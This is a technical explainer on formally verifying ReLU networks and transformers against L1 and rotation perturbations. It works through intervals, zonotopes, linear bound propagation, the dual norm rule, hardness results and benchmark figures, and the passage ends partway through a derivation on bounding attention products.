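# Precision and scalability in verifying neural networks against L1 and rotation perturbations

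## What does a neural network verifier prove, and what do precision and scalability mean?

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove facts about trained neural networks. Most of the work is about robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. An image classifier can label a photo correctly but mislabel it after a change too small for a person to notice. Testing cannot rule out such failures, because even a narrow range of allowed changes contains too many images to test. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) notes that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat correctly, whereas robustness is a sensible requirement for almost any classifier.

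A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has a stated property for every input in a given set. The most mature verifiers work best when each pixel can vary independently within a fixed range. L1 perturbations, in which the total change summed over all pixels is limited, and rotations of the whole image don't fit this case well, and standard verifiers tend to become imprecise, slow or both when handling them.

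A ReLU classifier alternates between two operations. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces negative values with zero: ReLU(h) = max(0, h). The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, describe a property as a pair of formulas: a precondition, which fixes the set of inputs, and a postcondition, which fixes the acceptable outputs. For local robustness, the precondition describes a neighbourhood of one test image, such as all its rotations by up to a few degrees, and the postcondition requires the true class to score highest on every input in that neighbourhood. The margin is the true class's score minus a rival's, and the network is robust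 exactly when the smallest margin over the neighbourhood is positive for every rival class. A proof covers only that image and its neighbourhood.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A verifier for ReLU networks can be both, but it can take a very long time to run. Each ReLU is either off (output zero) or on (output equal to input), and once the on/off pattern is fixed, the network is affine and easy to analyse. With k undecided ReLUs, there can be 2ᵏ patterns. Singh and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that robustness verification of these networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm runs in polynomial time in the worst case.

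Fast verifiers therefore over-approximate, computing a lower bound on the margin that is valid but may be too low. A positive bound proves robustness, while a negative one means that either a counterexample exists or the bound was too loose. Precision is how close the computed bounds are to the true range of the outputs. Scalability is how time and memory grow with the network, the image and the number of perturbation parameters.

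### Three abstract domains on one small network

An abstract domain is a family of simple shapes that a verifier uses to enclose sets of values. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each free to move between −1 and 1. Its two hidden neurons first compute

p = x₁ − x₂ + 1 and q = x₁ + x₂,

and then a = ReLU(p) and b = ReLU(q). The true class scores a + 1.6 and the rival scores b, so the margin is m = a − b + 1.6. At the centre, (0, 0), the margin is 2.6. Its true minimum over the square is 0.6, for instance at (1, 1). The network is robust here, and the question is which methods can prove it.

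Intervals give each neuron a lower and an upper limit. Here p lies in [−1, 3] and q in [−2, 2], so a lies in [0, 3] and b in [0, 2]. The worst combination, a = 0 and b = 2, gives 0 − 2 + 1.6 = −0.4, so the proof fails. But that combination cannot occur, because b reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and then a is 1. Intervals don't capture the two neurons' dependence on the same inputs. The reachable pairs of p and q fill a diamond of area 8, while the intervals describe the rectangle around it, of area 16.

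Zonotopes keep that dependence. Each value becomes a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, each between −1 and 1. With x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, the affine layer gives p = 1 + e₁ − e₂ and q = e₁ + e₂, which is the diamond exactly. The ReLU is where precision goes. A zonotope cannot bend, so the verifier covers the bent graph of the ReLU with a slanted band and adds a fresh noise term for the band's height:

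a = 1.125 + 0.75e₁ − 0.75e₂ + 0.375e₃

b = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ + 0.5e₄

The margin becomes 2.225 + 0.25e₁ − 1.25e₂ + 0.375e₃ − 0.5e₄, whose minimum is −0.15. This bound is tighter than the one from intervals, but it is still negative, so it is not a proof. The band even allows a to fall to −0.75, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

Linear bound propagation, the method of the verifiers CROWN and DeepPoly, bounds each neuron by linear functions of earlier neurons and substitutes back to the input. For the ReLU it draws on the triangle relaxation. If a ReLU's input ranges from l (negative) to u (positive), the smallest convex region containing its graph is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). No tighter convex enclosure of a single ReLU exists when only the range of its input is known. For b, the upper edge of the triangle is q/2 + 1. For a, the method needs one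 line from below, and αp is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1. Substituting both gives

m ≥ (α − ½)x₁ − (α + ½)x₂ + α + 0.6,

and the minimum of the right-hand side over the square is 0.1 − |α − ½|. With α at 0 or 1 the bound is −0.4, no better than intervals and worse than the zonotope. With α = ½ it is 0.1, and the network is proved robust. So linear bounds do not automatically beat zonotopes; a good deal depends on the slopes, and a refinement named α-CROWN searches for good ones by gradient ascent. Keeping all three sides of every triangle and solving a linear program would also give 0.1 here, usually at a higher cost.

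A gap of 0.5 remains between 0.1 and the true 0.6. At the point (0, 1), the neuron b equals 1 but the upper edge of its triangle is at 1.5, which accounts for the entire gap. This is functional loss, which comes from replacing a nonlinear function with linear bounds. The intervals failed because of geometric loss, which comes from enclosing a set (the diamond) in a larger, simpler shape (the rectangle). Geometric loss also increases functional loss, because a loose shape early in the network widens the ranges of later neurons and so enlarges their triangles, whose area is |l|·u/2.

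More precise methods take more computation. Interval analysis stores two numbers per neuron and takes roughly as much work as two ordinary runs of the network. A zonotope needs a coefficient for every noise term in every neuron, and each undecided ReLU adds a term. Linear bound propagation substitutes backwards through all earlier layers, and repeats this for every layer whose ranges it needs. In a fully connected network of L layers with w neurons each, intervals take on the order of L·w² multiplications, and the other two methods take up to about L²·w³/2. For 10 layers of 1,000 neurons, that is about ten million multiplications for intervals and up to about fifty billion for the other two.

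A verifier can also bound the margin using a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If the margin changes by at most K when no input moves by more than 1, then within a radius of ε it cannot fall below its central value minus Kε. The best constant for the small network is 2, which gives a bound of 2.6 − 2 = 0.6, exactly the true minimum, but this constant is hard to find. Multiplying the worst-case factors of the two affine layers takes little computation, but it gives a constant of 2 × 2 = 4 and a bound of 2.6 − 4 = −1.4.

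### Splitting into cases, and why boxes are convenient

If the constant 1.6 were 1.2, the true minimum would be 0.2 and the network would still be robust, but the best linear bound would be −0.3. Branch-and-bound handles this by splitting the problem into cases, bounding each, and splitting further wherever the bound is too loose. Here we can split on the sign of q. If q is negative or zero, then b = 0 and the margin is at least 1.2. If q is positive, then b = q without relaxation, and setting α = 1 gives m ≥ p − q + 1.2 = 2.2 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.2, so one split is enough to recover the true minimum. Tools can also split the input range, which works well when there are few inputs. For ReLU networks, repeated splitting on neurons gives a complete method, but the number of cases can double with every undecided neuron, so the added precision can greatly increase running time.

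The square in this example is an L∞ ball: all inputs in which no coordinate differs from the original by more than a radius ε. Such a ball is a box, so intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds can all describe it exactly, and the first enclosure costs nothing. The last step is easy too. The minimum of a linear function w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ over the ball around c is

w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|),

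because each coordinate can go to its own worst end without regard to the others. In an L1 ball a change in one coordinate uses up the allowance of the rest, and in a rotated image all the pixels move together.

### How far L∞ verification has come

The best public measure is VNN-COMP, a yearly competition in which the organisers run all entries on the same problems and on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), α,β-CROWN won by combining linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers produced with an AI coding agent in two months, came second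 with 3,108 instances. α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, after its developers added a step for discarding parts of the search early, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). They reported that this step cut running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

Easy instances somewhat inflate the 94% success rate. Nearly a third of the instances come from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. It solved 80% of instances on residual networks for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photos in 100 classes, and 61.5% on two small vision transformers, where colour values could change by up to 1/255 of their range. It also proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters, so difficulty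 does not depend on size alone. Those properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values.

The competition also gives a rough idea of how much splitting helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, searches for a counterexample and then applies linear bound propagation without splitting. It completed 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because the winner has other refinements and some benchmarks leave out whatever plain CROWN can already prove. The gap also varied by benchmark. On malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and the winner proved 121, so splitting added almost nothing. On a set of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, SuperSimple proved 54 and the winner proved 139.

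Soundness is harder to score than speed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all instances with counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues repeat their warning that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks for incorrect results or missing counterexamples, so its perfect score is weak evidence that its proofs are correct. To help check soundness, the organisers include some problems with known answers. One set encodes logic puzzles as ReLU networks, a practical use of the NP-completeness result, and another hides counterexamples where the usual attacks are unlikely to find them. The winner's only penalty came from the hidden counterexamples.

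Some recent work improves scalability without changing precision. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, a system that avoids bookkeeping that general-purpose verifiers repeat in every run. The network's layout mostly determines which coefficients of a linear bound can be nonzero. If two successive convolutions each take three neighbouring values, a bound on one output involves at most five neighbouring inputs, whatever the weights are. Scepter works out this structure once per architecture, so that only the numbers have to be computed in each run. In exact arithmetic, the bounds are provably the same as before. On graphics processors, Scepter ran the DeepPoly analysis 5.69 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, the library underneath α,β-CROWN. It also completed the analysis on VGG-16, which has 13.6 million neurons,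 while the largest network that any competing DeepPoly implementation completed had about 968,000.

A verifier can finish its analysis without proving robustness if its bounds are too loose, and running the same analysis faster does not tighten them. Speed does help indirectly, because branch-and-bound repeats the analysis many times. With the same splitting procedure and 25 seconds per problem, Scepter proved 68 properties on which auto_LiRPA ran out of time.

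Nearly all of this progress concerns boxes. None of the published benchmark descriptions for 2026 mentions an L1 ball or a set of rotated images, though a few new benchmarks still lack descriptions. The sentence classifiers are verified on boxes. The MetaRoom benchmark starts from a moving camera but converts the motion into lower and upper limits for each pixel, so the verifier still receives a box. Some benchmarks are partial exceptions. One control benchmark uses ring-shaped regions, defined by limits on a function of the state. Another places an image-generating network in front of a digit classifier, so that a small region of the generator's inputs represents a family of sheared digits.

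The file format does not restrict competition problems to boxes. Entries read their problems in VNN-LIB, and the grammar in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) allows sums, products and comparisons of input values, which is enough to describe many other sets. (Roy, Antony and colleagues write that version 1.0 had the same arithmetic, but Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic constraints among the things version 1.0 could not express.) The grammar has no absolute value, so an L1 ball over n pixels would need either 2ⁿ linear inequalities or a small helper network that adds up the changes. Even when the file describes a set that is not a box, a verifier can still draw a box around it.

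### Reading certified accuracy

Papers on verification usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust for the stated perturbation. Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, the share classified correctly with no perturbation, or accuracy under attack, the share for which a search finds no counterexample. When it is lower than these, the network may be fragile, or the verifier may have failed to prove robustness for inputs that are robust.

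Figures in the 2026 competition report show how much this can matter. α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds per image analysing networks that their developer had trained specifically to be verifiable. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photos, with a radius of 2/255, one convolutional network had a clean accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04%. The verifier ran out of time on 6.58% of the images, so the share on which the network is truly robust is between 66.04% and 72.62%. A wider version of the same network had a clean accuracy of 85.37% and a certified accuracy of only 60.28%, but 14.33% of the images were unresolved, so its true figure could be as high as 74.61%. The wider network may therefore be the more robust of the two, despite its lower certified accuracy. At the larger radius of 8/255, the original design had a clean accuracy of 57.19% and a certified accuracy of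 35.49%, with just 1.34% unresolved, so nearly all of the gap is due to the network rather than the verifier.

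## Why is an L1 ball harder to verify than an L∞ ball?

An L1 ball of radius ε around an image contains every image whose absolute pixel changes add up to at most ε. It allows a change of ε in one pixel or ε/100 in each of a hundred pixels, whereas an L∞ ball of the same radius allows a change of ε in every pixel. An L2 ball lies between the two and limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, call L1 perturbations complementary to L2 and L∞ perturbations because they change only a few pixels.

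### The shape of the ball

In two dimensions the L1 ball is a diamond, in three it is an octahedron, and in n dimensions it is called a cross-polytope. Its 2n corners are the points where the whole perturbation budget goes to raising or lowering one coordinate. It has one flat face for every way of giving each coordinate a plus or minus sign, which makes 2ⁿ faces. An L∞ ball instead has 2ⁿ corners and 2n faces. An image from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels, so an L1 ball around it has 1,568 corners and about 10²³⁶ faces.

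The smallest box around the L1 ball is the L∞ ball of the same radius, because each coordinate on its own can move by the full ε. The box has volume (2ε)ⁿ. The L1 ball has volume (2ε)ⁿ/n!, because it fills a volume of εⁿ/n! in each of the 2ⁿ regions defined by the signs of the coordinates. The box is therefore n! times as large, which is a factor of 2 in two dimensions, 6 in three and 3,628,800 in ten. Volume exaggerates the problem, though, since a proof depends on how far the outputs can move. A more useful measure is the L1 distance from the centre to a corner of the box, which is nε, or n times the ball's limit of ε.

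The L1 ball is a zonotope in two dimensions, where it is a diamond, but not in three or more. A zonotope verifier therefore has to enclose it in a larger zonotope before the first layer. Every face of a zonotope is itself a zonotope, so it must look the same when reflected through its own centre. In three dimensions the L1 ball is an octahedron, whose faces are triangles, and a triangle reflected through its centre points the other way. In higher dimensions the faces are simplices, the counterparts of triangles, which also lack this symmetry.

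Although the L1 ball has 2ⁿ faces, a linear program can describe it exactly with only 2n + 1 inequalities by adding one helper variable uᵢ per pixel. If δᵢ is the change in pixel i, the constraints are −uᵢ ≤ δᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every pixel and u₁ + … + uₙ ≤ ε. However, the boxes and zonotopes that fast verifiers use cannot represent the ball exactly.

### The dual norm rule

Linear bound propagation needs only one thing from the input set: how far a linear function a·x = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ can move over it. For the L1 ball,

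|a·δ| ≤ |a₁||δ₁| + … + |aₙ||δₙ| ≤ (largest |aᵢ|) × (|δ₁| + … + |δₙ|) ≤ ε × (largest |aᵢ|).

Spending the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest |aᵢ| reaches this limit, so the bound is exact. Over a box, the contributions of all the coordinates add up. The greatest possible change in a·x is therefore

- ε × (largest |aᵢ|) over the L1 ball,
- ε × √(a₁² + … + aₙ²) over the L2 ball,
- ε × (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|) over the L∞ ball.

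Under the dual norm rule, if a perturbation's Lp norm is at most ε, the most it can change a linear function is ε times the Lq norm of the function's coefficients, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. L1 and L∞ are each other's duals, and L2 is its own.

The two rules can give very different ranges. Consider a hidden neuron with 784 weights, each 0.05 or −0.05, and let ε be 1. Its input can move by at most 0.05 over the L1 ball, but by up to 39.2 over the box. If the neuron's input is 1 at the centre, the neuron is on for every image in the L1 ball, but a verifier that starts from the box has to treat it as undecided.

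The rule also takes very little computation. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used it to bound every neuron of a ReLU network in closed form, without an optimisation solver, for any p from 1 to infinity. Minimising a linear bound is therefore as easy over an L1 ball as over a box, and the difficulty is in constructing a good linear bound.

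### Where the precision goes

Take two inputs centred at zero, with ε = 1, and two hidden neurons whose inputs are

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂.

The output is y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂). Its largest value over the L1 ball is 2, at the point (1, 0).

Suppose a verifier first replaces the ball with the box around it. Both z₁ and z₂ then range from −2 to 2, and the upper edge of each neuron's triangle relaxation is z/2 + 1. Adding the two edges gives y ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2, which can be as large as 3. With the dual norm rule, each neuron ranges only from −1 to 1, because its largest weight is 1. The upper edge drops to z/2 + ½, and the bound becomes y ≤ x₁ + 1, whose maximum is 2, the true maximum over the ball. The true maximum over the whole box is also 2, so the extra 1 in the first bound comes entirely from the box widening the neurons' ranges and thus enlarging their triangles.

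Exact ranges are not always enough. Consider a network that adds up the positive parts of its n inputs,

f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(xₙ),

again centred at zero. Over the L1 ball the largest value of f is ε, since the positive parts cannot add up to more than the budget. Over the box it is nε. Now treat the input exactly. Each xᵢ ranges from −ε to ε, and no tighter range is correct, so the upper edge of each triangle is xᵢ/2 + ε/2. Adding them gives

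f(x) ≤ (x₁ + … + xₙ)/2 + nε/2.

The sum of the inputs is at most ε by the dual norm rule, so the bound is (n + 1)ε/2. For n = 784 and ε = 1, the true maximum is 1. The box gives a bound of 784, while using exact ranges and then triangle relaxations gives 392.5, so accounting for the shape of the input set only halves the error.

The remaining error comes from the hidden neurons. At x = (ε, 0, …, 0), one neuron outputs ε and the others output 0, but the upper edge of a triangle at 0 is ε/2, so each of the other n − 1 neurons adds a surplus of ε/2. Each range is correct on its own, since any one neuron can reach ε. But although the verifier avoided a box around the inputs, these separate ranges form a box around the hidden neurons, which ignores the budget the neurons share.

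A better linear bound exists. Since ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, the sum of all the ReLUs is at most (x₁ + … + xₙ)/2 + ε/2 anywhere in the ball, and the maximum of this bound is exactly ε. It has the same slopes as the triangle bound, but its constant is ε/2 instead of nε/2. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that the best linear bound over the true input set loses no precision. Searching through all such bounds is intractable, however, so fast verifiers construct bounds that hold over a box, where they can treat each neuron separately.

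The table compares the three balls on this network, with n = 784 and ε = 1. For each ball, the verifier uses the exact dual norm rule for the inputs and triangle relaxations for the neurons.

| Allowed set | True maximum | Bound from triangles | Bound divided by truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ ball | nε = 784 | nε = 784 | 1 |
| L2 ball | √n·ε = 28 | (n + √n)ε/2 = 406 | 14.5 |
| L1 ball | ε = 1 | (n + 1)ε/2 = 392.5 | 392.5 |

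The triangle bound is exact for the L∞ ball because the neurons can all reach ε together. For the L2 ball, an attacker does best by moving every input by ε/√n, which makes the sum √n·ε. The ratio of the bound to the true maximum grows in proportion to √n for the L2 ball and to n for the L1 ball.

Branch-and-bound helps little here, because fixing the sign of one neuron lowers the bound by at most ε/2 and does not change the surplus of the other neurons. A verifier that splits on neuron signs would need about 587 splits along every branch, or more than 10¹⁷⁶ cases, just to prove that the sum stays below 100.

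This network is an extreme case, because nothing in it offsets the surplus. The best evidence that trained networks have the same problem concerns L2 balls. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, call the problem geometric loss and report results for a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons and an L2 radius of 8/255. α-CROWN, the version of linear bound propagation that optimises its slopes, proved 2.5% of the test images robust, while an attack showed that the true share is at most 72.5%. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers, which takes about a second, proved 47.5% robust. That method is crude, but it measures distance in the L2 norm throughout instead of using boxes.

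The network's developers had trained it to have a small Lipschitz constant, which favours the crude method. On five networks without such training, the crude method proved no inputs robust and α-CROWN proved at most 5% robust, while attacks failed on between 53% and 98.5% of inputs. Neither a box around the hidden neurons nor a single Lipschitz constant was precise enough for those networks.

### The limits on pixel values

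Pixel values usually range from 0 to 1, so a pixel at 0.2 can fall by only 0.2, however large the budget. Croce and Hein therefore define the set of allowed images as the part of the L1 ball that lies inside [0, 1]ⁿ. These limits also apply to the other balls, but they matter most for L1 because its usual radii are much larger. Croce and Hein use a radius of 12 for L1 and give 0.5 as standard for L2 and 8/255 for L∞. Each corner of an L1 ball of radius 12 moves a single pixel by 12, far outside the range from 0 to 1, so no corner is a valid image.

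If ε is 1 or more, the budget is enough to move any one pixel to 0 or 1, so the smallest box around the allowed set is [0, 1]ⁿ. A verifier that uses only this box would have to prove that the network gives the same answer for every possible image, which is false for any useful classifier.

A linear function still has an exact minimum that is easy to compute. Each unit of budget spent on pixel i changes a·x by |aᵢ|, so the best strategy is to start with the pixel that has the largest |aᵢ|, push it to its limit, and carry on with the next largest until the budget runs out. Take a = (3, 2, 1), x₀ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.5) and ε = 1, and make a·x as small as possible:

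- The pixel with coefficient 3 can fall by only 0.2, which lowers the total by 0.6 and leaves a budget of 0.8.
- The pixel with coefficient 2 falls by 0.5, which lowers the total by 1.0 and leaves 0.3.
- The pixel with coefficient 1 falls by the remaining 0.3, which lowers the total by 0.3.

The greatest possible decrease is 1.9. The plain dual norm rule gives 3, which is looser than the bound from ignoring the budget, since turning all three pixels black lowers a·x by only 2.1. The range is no longer symmetric, because the greatest possible increase is 2.8. The method only has to sort the coefficients, so it adds little to the running time. A verifier that leaves out the pixel limits is still sound, because the full ball contains every allowed image, but its bounds are looser.

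The pixel limits also spread the worst-case change over more colour values. In the full L1 ball, the worst change to a linear function alters a single value. Croce and Hein calculated that with pixel limits, the worst change to a random image usually alters more than 2ε values, because each value can move only half a unit on average in the required direction. At ε = 12, that is roughly 24 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The limits also give the allowed set far more corners. Around a uniformly grey CIFAR-10 image, each corner has exactly 24 values at 0 or 1, so there are about 10⁶⁷ corners, compared with 6,144 for the full ball.

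Attacks must also stay within both the L1 ball and the pixel range from 0 to 1. Earlier L1 attacks moved a candidate image back into the ball and then clipped its pixels to that range. Croce and Hein proved that the result is never farther from the original image than an exact projection onto the intersection, and is often closer, so these attacks missed part of the allowed set. Earlier papers therefore overestimated L1 robustness. A weak attack also makes a verifier look less precise than it is, because it sets the upper bound on certified accuracy too high.

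### What complexity theory adds

Weng and colleagues also proved a limit on what any fast algorithm can guarantee for L1 balls. Let r₀ be the smallest L1 change that alters the network's answer, and let r ≤ r₀ be a radius that an algorithm certifies as safe. The approximation ratio r₀/r measures how far the certificate falls short. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for every ReLU network with n neurons, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. They also proved a version under the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. In that case, even an algorithm running in 2 to the power o(nᶜ) time, for some fixed c between 0 and 1, cannot guarantee this ratio.

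The proof turns set cover into a network. Set cover is the classic problem of finding the smallest number of given sets that together contain every element of a collection. Weng and colleagues gave the network one input per set, all starting at 0, where an input of 1 means that the set is chosen. Choosing a set therefore adds exactly 1 to the L1 distance. With d sets, an input counts as chosen only if it exceeds 1 − 1/d, so half-chosen sets don't count. For each element, the network takes the maximum over the sets that contain it, and the output is the minimum over all elements. The output is positive only if the chosen sets cover everything, so the smallest L1 change that makes it positive is the size of the smallest cover, to within a factor of 1 − 1/d. Computer scientists already knew that approximating the smallest cover of n elements to within a factor of about ln n is NP-hard.

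The proof treats n as the number of elements to cover, but building the maxima and minima from ReLUs requires more neurons than that. The increase is polynomial, so the constant in front of the logarithm may be smaller than 1, but the growth is still logarithmic. The counterexamples in the construction use only the values 0 and 1, so the result also holds when inputs must stay within the pixel limits.

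The argument depends on the L1 norm, because L1 distance counts how many sets are chosen. In the L∞ norm, the distance is no larger when every set is chosen than when only one is, so the construction cannot be used to find the smallest cover. Exact verification is still NP-complete for the L∞ norm.

Later results do not single out L1 as the harder norm. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard for every p, including 1 and infinity, even with one hidden layer. For L1, this constant is the largest absolute entry of the gradient over all the pieces on which the network is linear. Having few inputs helps only to a limited degree. With d inputs and k hidden layers, the number of steps needed to list all the linear pieces grows like n^(dk). Under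 the exponential time hypothesis, any algorithm's exponent must grow at least in proportion to d.

L1 is the easier norm for networks whose weights after the first layer are all nonnegative. The output of such a network is a convex function of its input. Froese and colleagues showed that computing its L1 Lipschitz constant takes only 2n linear programs for n inputs, one for each corner of the L1 ball. Their method for L∞ needs 2ⁿ, one for each corner of the box, and an earlier result they cite implies that the L∞ problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Few classifiers benefit, because a margin is the difference between two scores, and the difference between two convex functions is usually not convex. Still, the result suggests that the difficulty with L1 comes largely from building verifiers around boxes rather than from the L1 ball itself.

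These worst-case hardness results imply that any polynomial-time verifier must be imprecise on some networks, but they don't show that it will be imprecise on a network trained to read digits. Weng and colleagues compared certified radii with the smallest adversarial changes an attack found on trained MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, averaging over 100 images. On a two-layer network, their best certified L1 radius was 5.10 and the smallest change found was 17.26, a ratio of 3.4. The ratio for L∞ was 4.2. On a three-layer network, the ratios were 6.8 for L1 and 6.7 for L∞. These ratios are upper limits on how far the certificates fell short, because a stronger attack might have found smaller changes.

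On these small networks, L1 was about as easy to bound as L∞, far from the factor of 392.5 in the sum of ReLUs. The radius may explain part of the difference. At a small radius, most neurons are certainly on or certainly off, so few need the triangles that lose precision. Chiu and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern for L2 balls. Different verifiers gave similar bounds at small radii, but the bounds from α-CROWN deteriorated much faster as the radius grew.

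## Which verifiers keep the shape of the L1 ball, and how much do they gain?

Several verifiers avoid enclosing the inputs in a box, which takes almost no extra computation. Avoiding a box around the hidden neurons is much harder, and most of the measured progress on that problem is for L2 balls.

### The dual norm in CROWN and its relatives

Linear bound propagation uses the shape of the allowed set only at its last step, when it applies the dual norm rule to a linear function of the input. A program written for boxes can therefore handle L1 with a change to one line of code. Weng and colleagues' Fast-Lin algorithm, CROWN and the auto_LiRPA library all apply this rule. Fast-Lin bounds a ReLU from below with a line parallel to the upper edge of its triangle, CROWN chooses a lower line with slope 0 or 1, and auto_LiRPA derives bounds automatically for many other kinds of layer. On the sum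 of 784 ReLUs, only the upper edges matter, so all three give the triangle bound of 392.5, about half the box bound.

Trained networks can gain much more than this factor of two. Some of the clearest measurements come from transformers, which turn each word of a text into a list of numbers, its embedding, and then combine the embeddings in attention layers. Here the perturbation changes the embedding of one word. In *GaLileo*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues used binary search to find the largest radius that a verifier could certify for each word. With CROWN-BaF, a version of CROWN for transformers, the average certified radius on a three-layer network was 1.686 for L1 and 0.033 for L∞.

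The ratio of those two numbers measures the gain from the dual norm rule. A verifier that first draws a box around the L1 ball must prove robustness over the whole box, so the largest L1 radius it can certify equals its largest certifiable L∞ radius. Keeping the ball's shape at the input therefore made the certified L1 radius about 51 times as large. Across the 20 networks that Zhang and colleagues tested with CROWN-BaF, the ratio ranged from about 28 to 59, and the running times for the two norms were similar.

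### DeepT's multi-norm zonotope

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, built the L1 norm into the abstract domain itself. Their verifier, DeepT, uses a multi-norm zonotope, which adds a second kind of noise term to the ordinary zonotope and describes a list of values as

c + Aφ + Bη.

Here c is the centre, and A and B are matrices of coefficients. The entries of η are the ordinary noise terms, each between −1 and 1, while the absolute values of the entries of φ add up to at most 1 (for an L2 perturbation, their squares do). Setting c to the original input, A to ε times the identity matrix and B to zero gives the L1 ball exactly, which an ordinary zonotope cannot do in three or more dimensions.

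The range of each value follows from the dual norm rule. Let a and b be the rows of A and B that belong to the value. The φ terms can move it by at most the largest |aⱼ|, and each ηⱼ can move it by a further |bⱼ|. The two kinds of noise vary independently, so the value ranges over exactly

cᵢ ± (largest |aⱼ| + |b₁| + |b₂| + …).

An affine layer only multiplies the matrices by its weights, which loses nothing. The loss comes at the ReLUs. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l (negative) and u (positive), and let λ = u/(u − l). The graph of the ReLU fits inside a band of slope λ, and DeepT's output for the neuron is

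λz − λl/2 − (λl/2)η′,

where η′ is a new noise term for the height of the band. Every undecided ReLU adds its own η′, and these terms do not share a budget, so together they form a box. A related domain in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) has a separate component for such box errors, and a ReLU generally makes that component nonzero.

For the sum of 784 ReLUs with ε = 1, each neuron's output is xᵢ/2 + ¼ + ¼ηᵢ. The constants add up to 196, the xᵢ/2 terms add at most ½ because Σ|xᵢ| ≤ 1, and the ηᵢ terms add at most another 196. The resulting bound is 392.5, the same as CROWN's.

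Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT certified average radii 28 times as large as those of the previous best method. Zhang and colleagues later compared DeepT with their own method. The table gives average L1 radii, with the time per word in brackets, for transformers with 128-dimensional embeddings that classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative.

| Layers | CROWN-BaF | GaLileo | DeepT | GaLileo with zonotopes |
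|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.573 (5.5 s) | 0.755 (5.4 s) | 0.795 (24.1 s) | 0.863 (12.1 s) |
| 6 | 0.022 (28.8 s) | 0.034 (20.8 s) | 0.243 (48.7 s) | 0.249 (24.5 s) |
| 12 | not reported | not reported | 0.088 (92.3 s) | 0.205 (52.5 s) |

The zonotope results come from a separate experiment, possibly on different sentences, so small differences between the two halves of the table mean little. But at six layers, DeepT's radius is 11 times CROWN-BaF's.

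This advantage probably comes mainly from how DeepT bounds the later layers, not from its L1 noise terms. CROWN-BaF already treats the input ball exactly. At six layers, DeepT's radius was about 16 times CROWN-BaF's for L2 and 19 times for L∞, where the L1 terms are not used. At three layers, the ratio was about 1.4 for all three norms. The L1 terms do help compared with a zonotope that starts from a box, since DeepT's L1 radii were 22 to 38 times its L∞ radii.

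### Newer transformer verifiers

Attention layers are hard to bound because they multiply values together and then apply softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. CROWN-BaF and DeepT break softmax into exponentials, a sum and a reciprocal, and bound each step, while GaLileo bounds it in one step as a function of all its inputs. Bounding softmax in one step increased the L1 radius by only 3% to 8% on the three-layer networks for SST, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment. The radius was 2.9 times as large on one six-layer Yelp network, at about the same speed.

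Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, worked on the products instead. Suppose q lies between q₁ and q₂, and k lies between k₁ and k₂. Since (q − q₁)(k₂ − k) cannot be negative, multiplying it out gives

qk ≤ k₂q + q₁k − q₁k₂,

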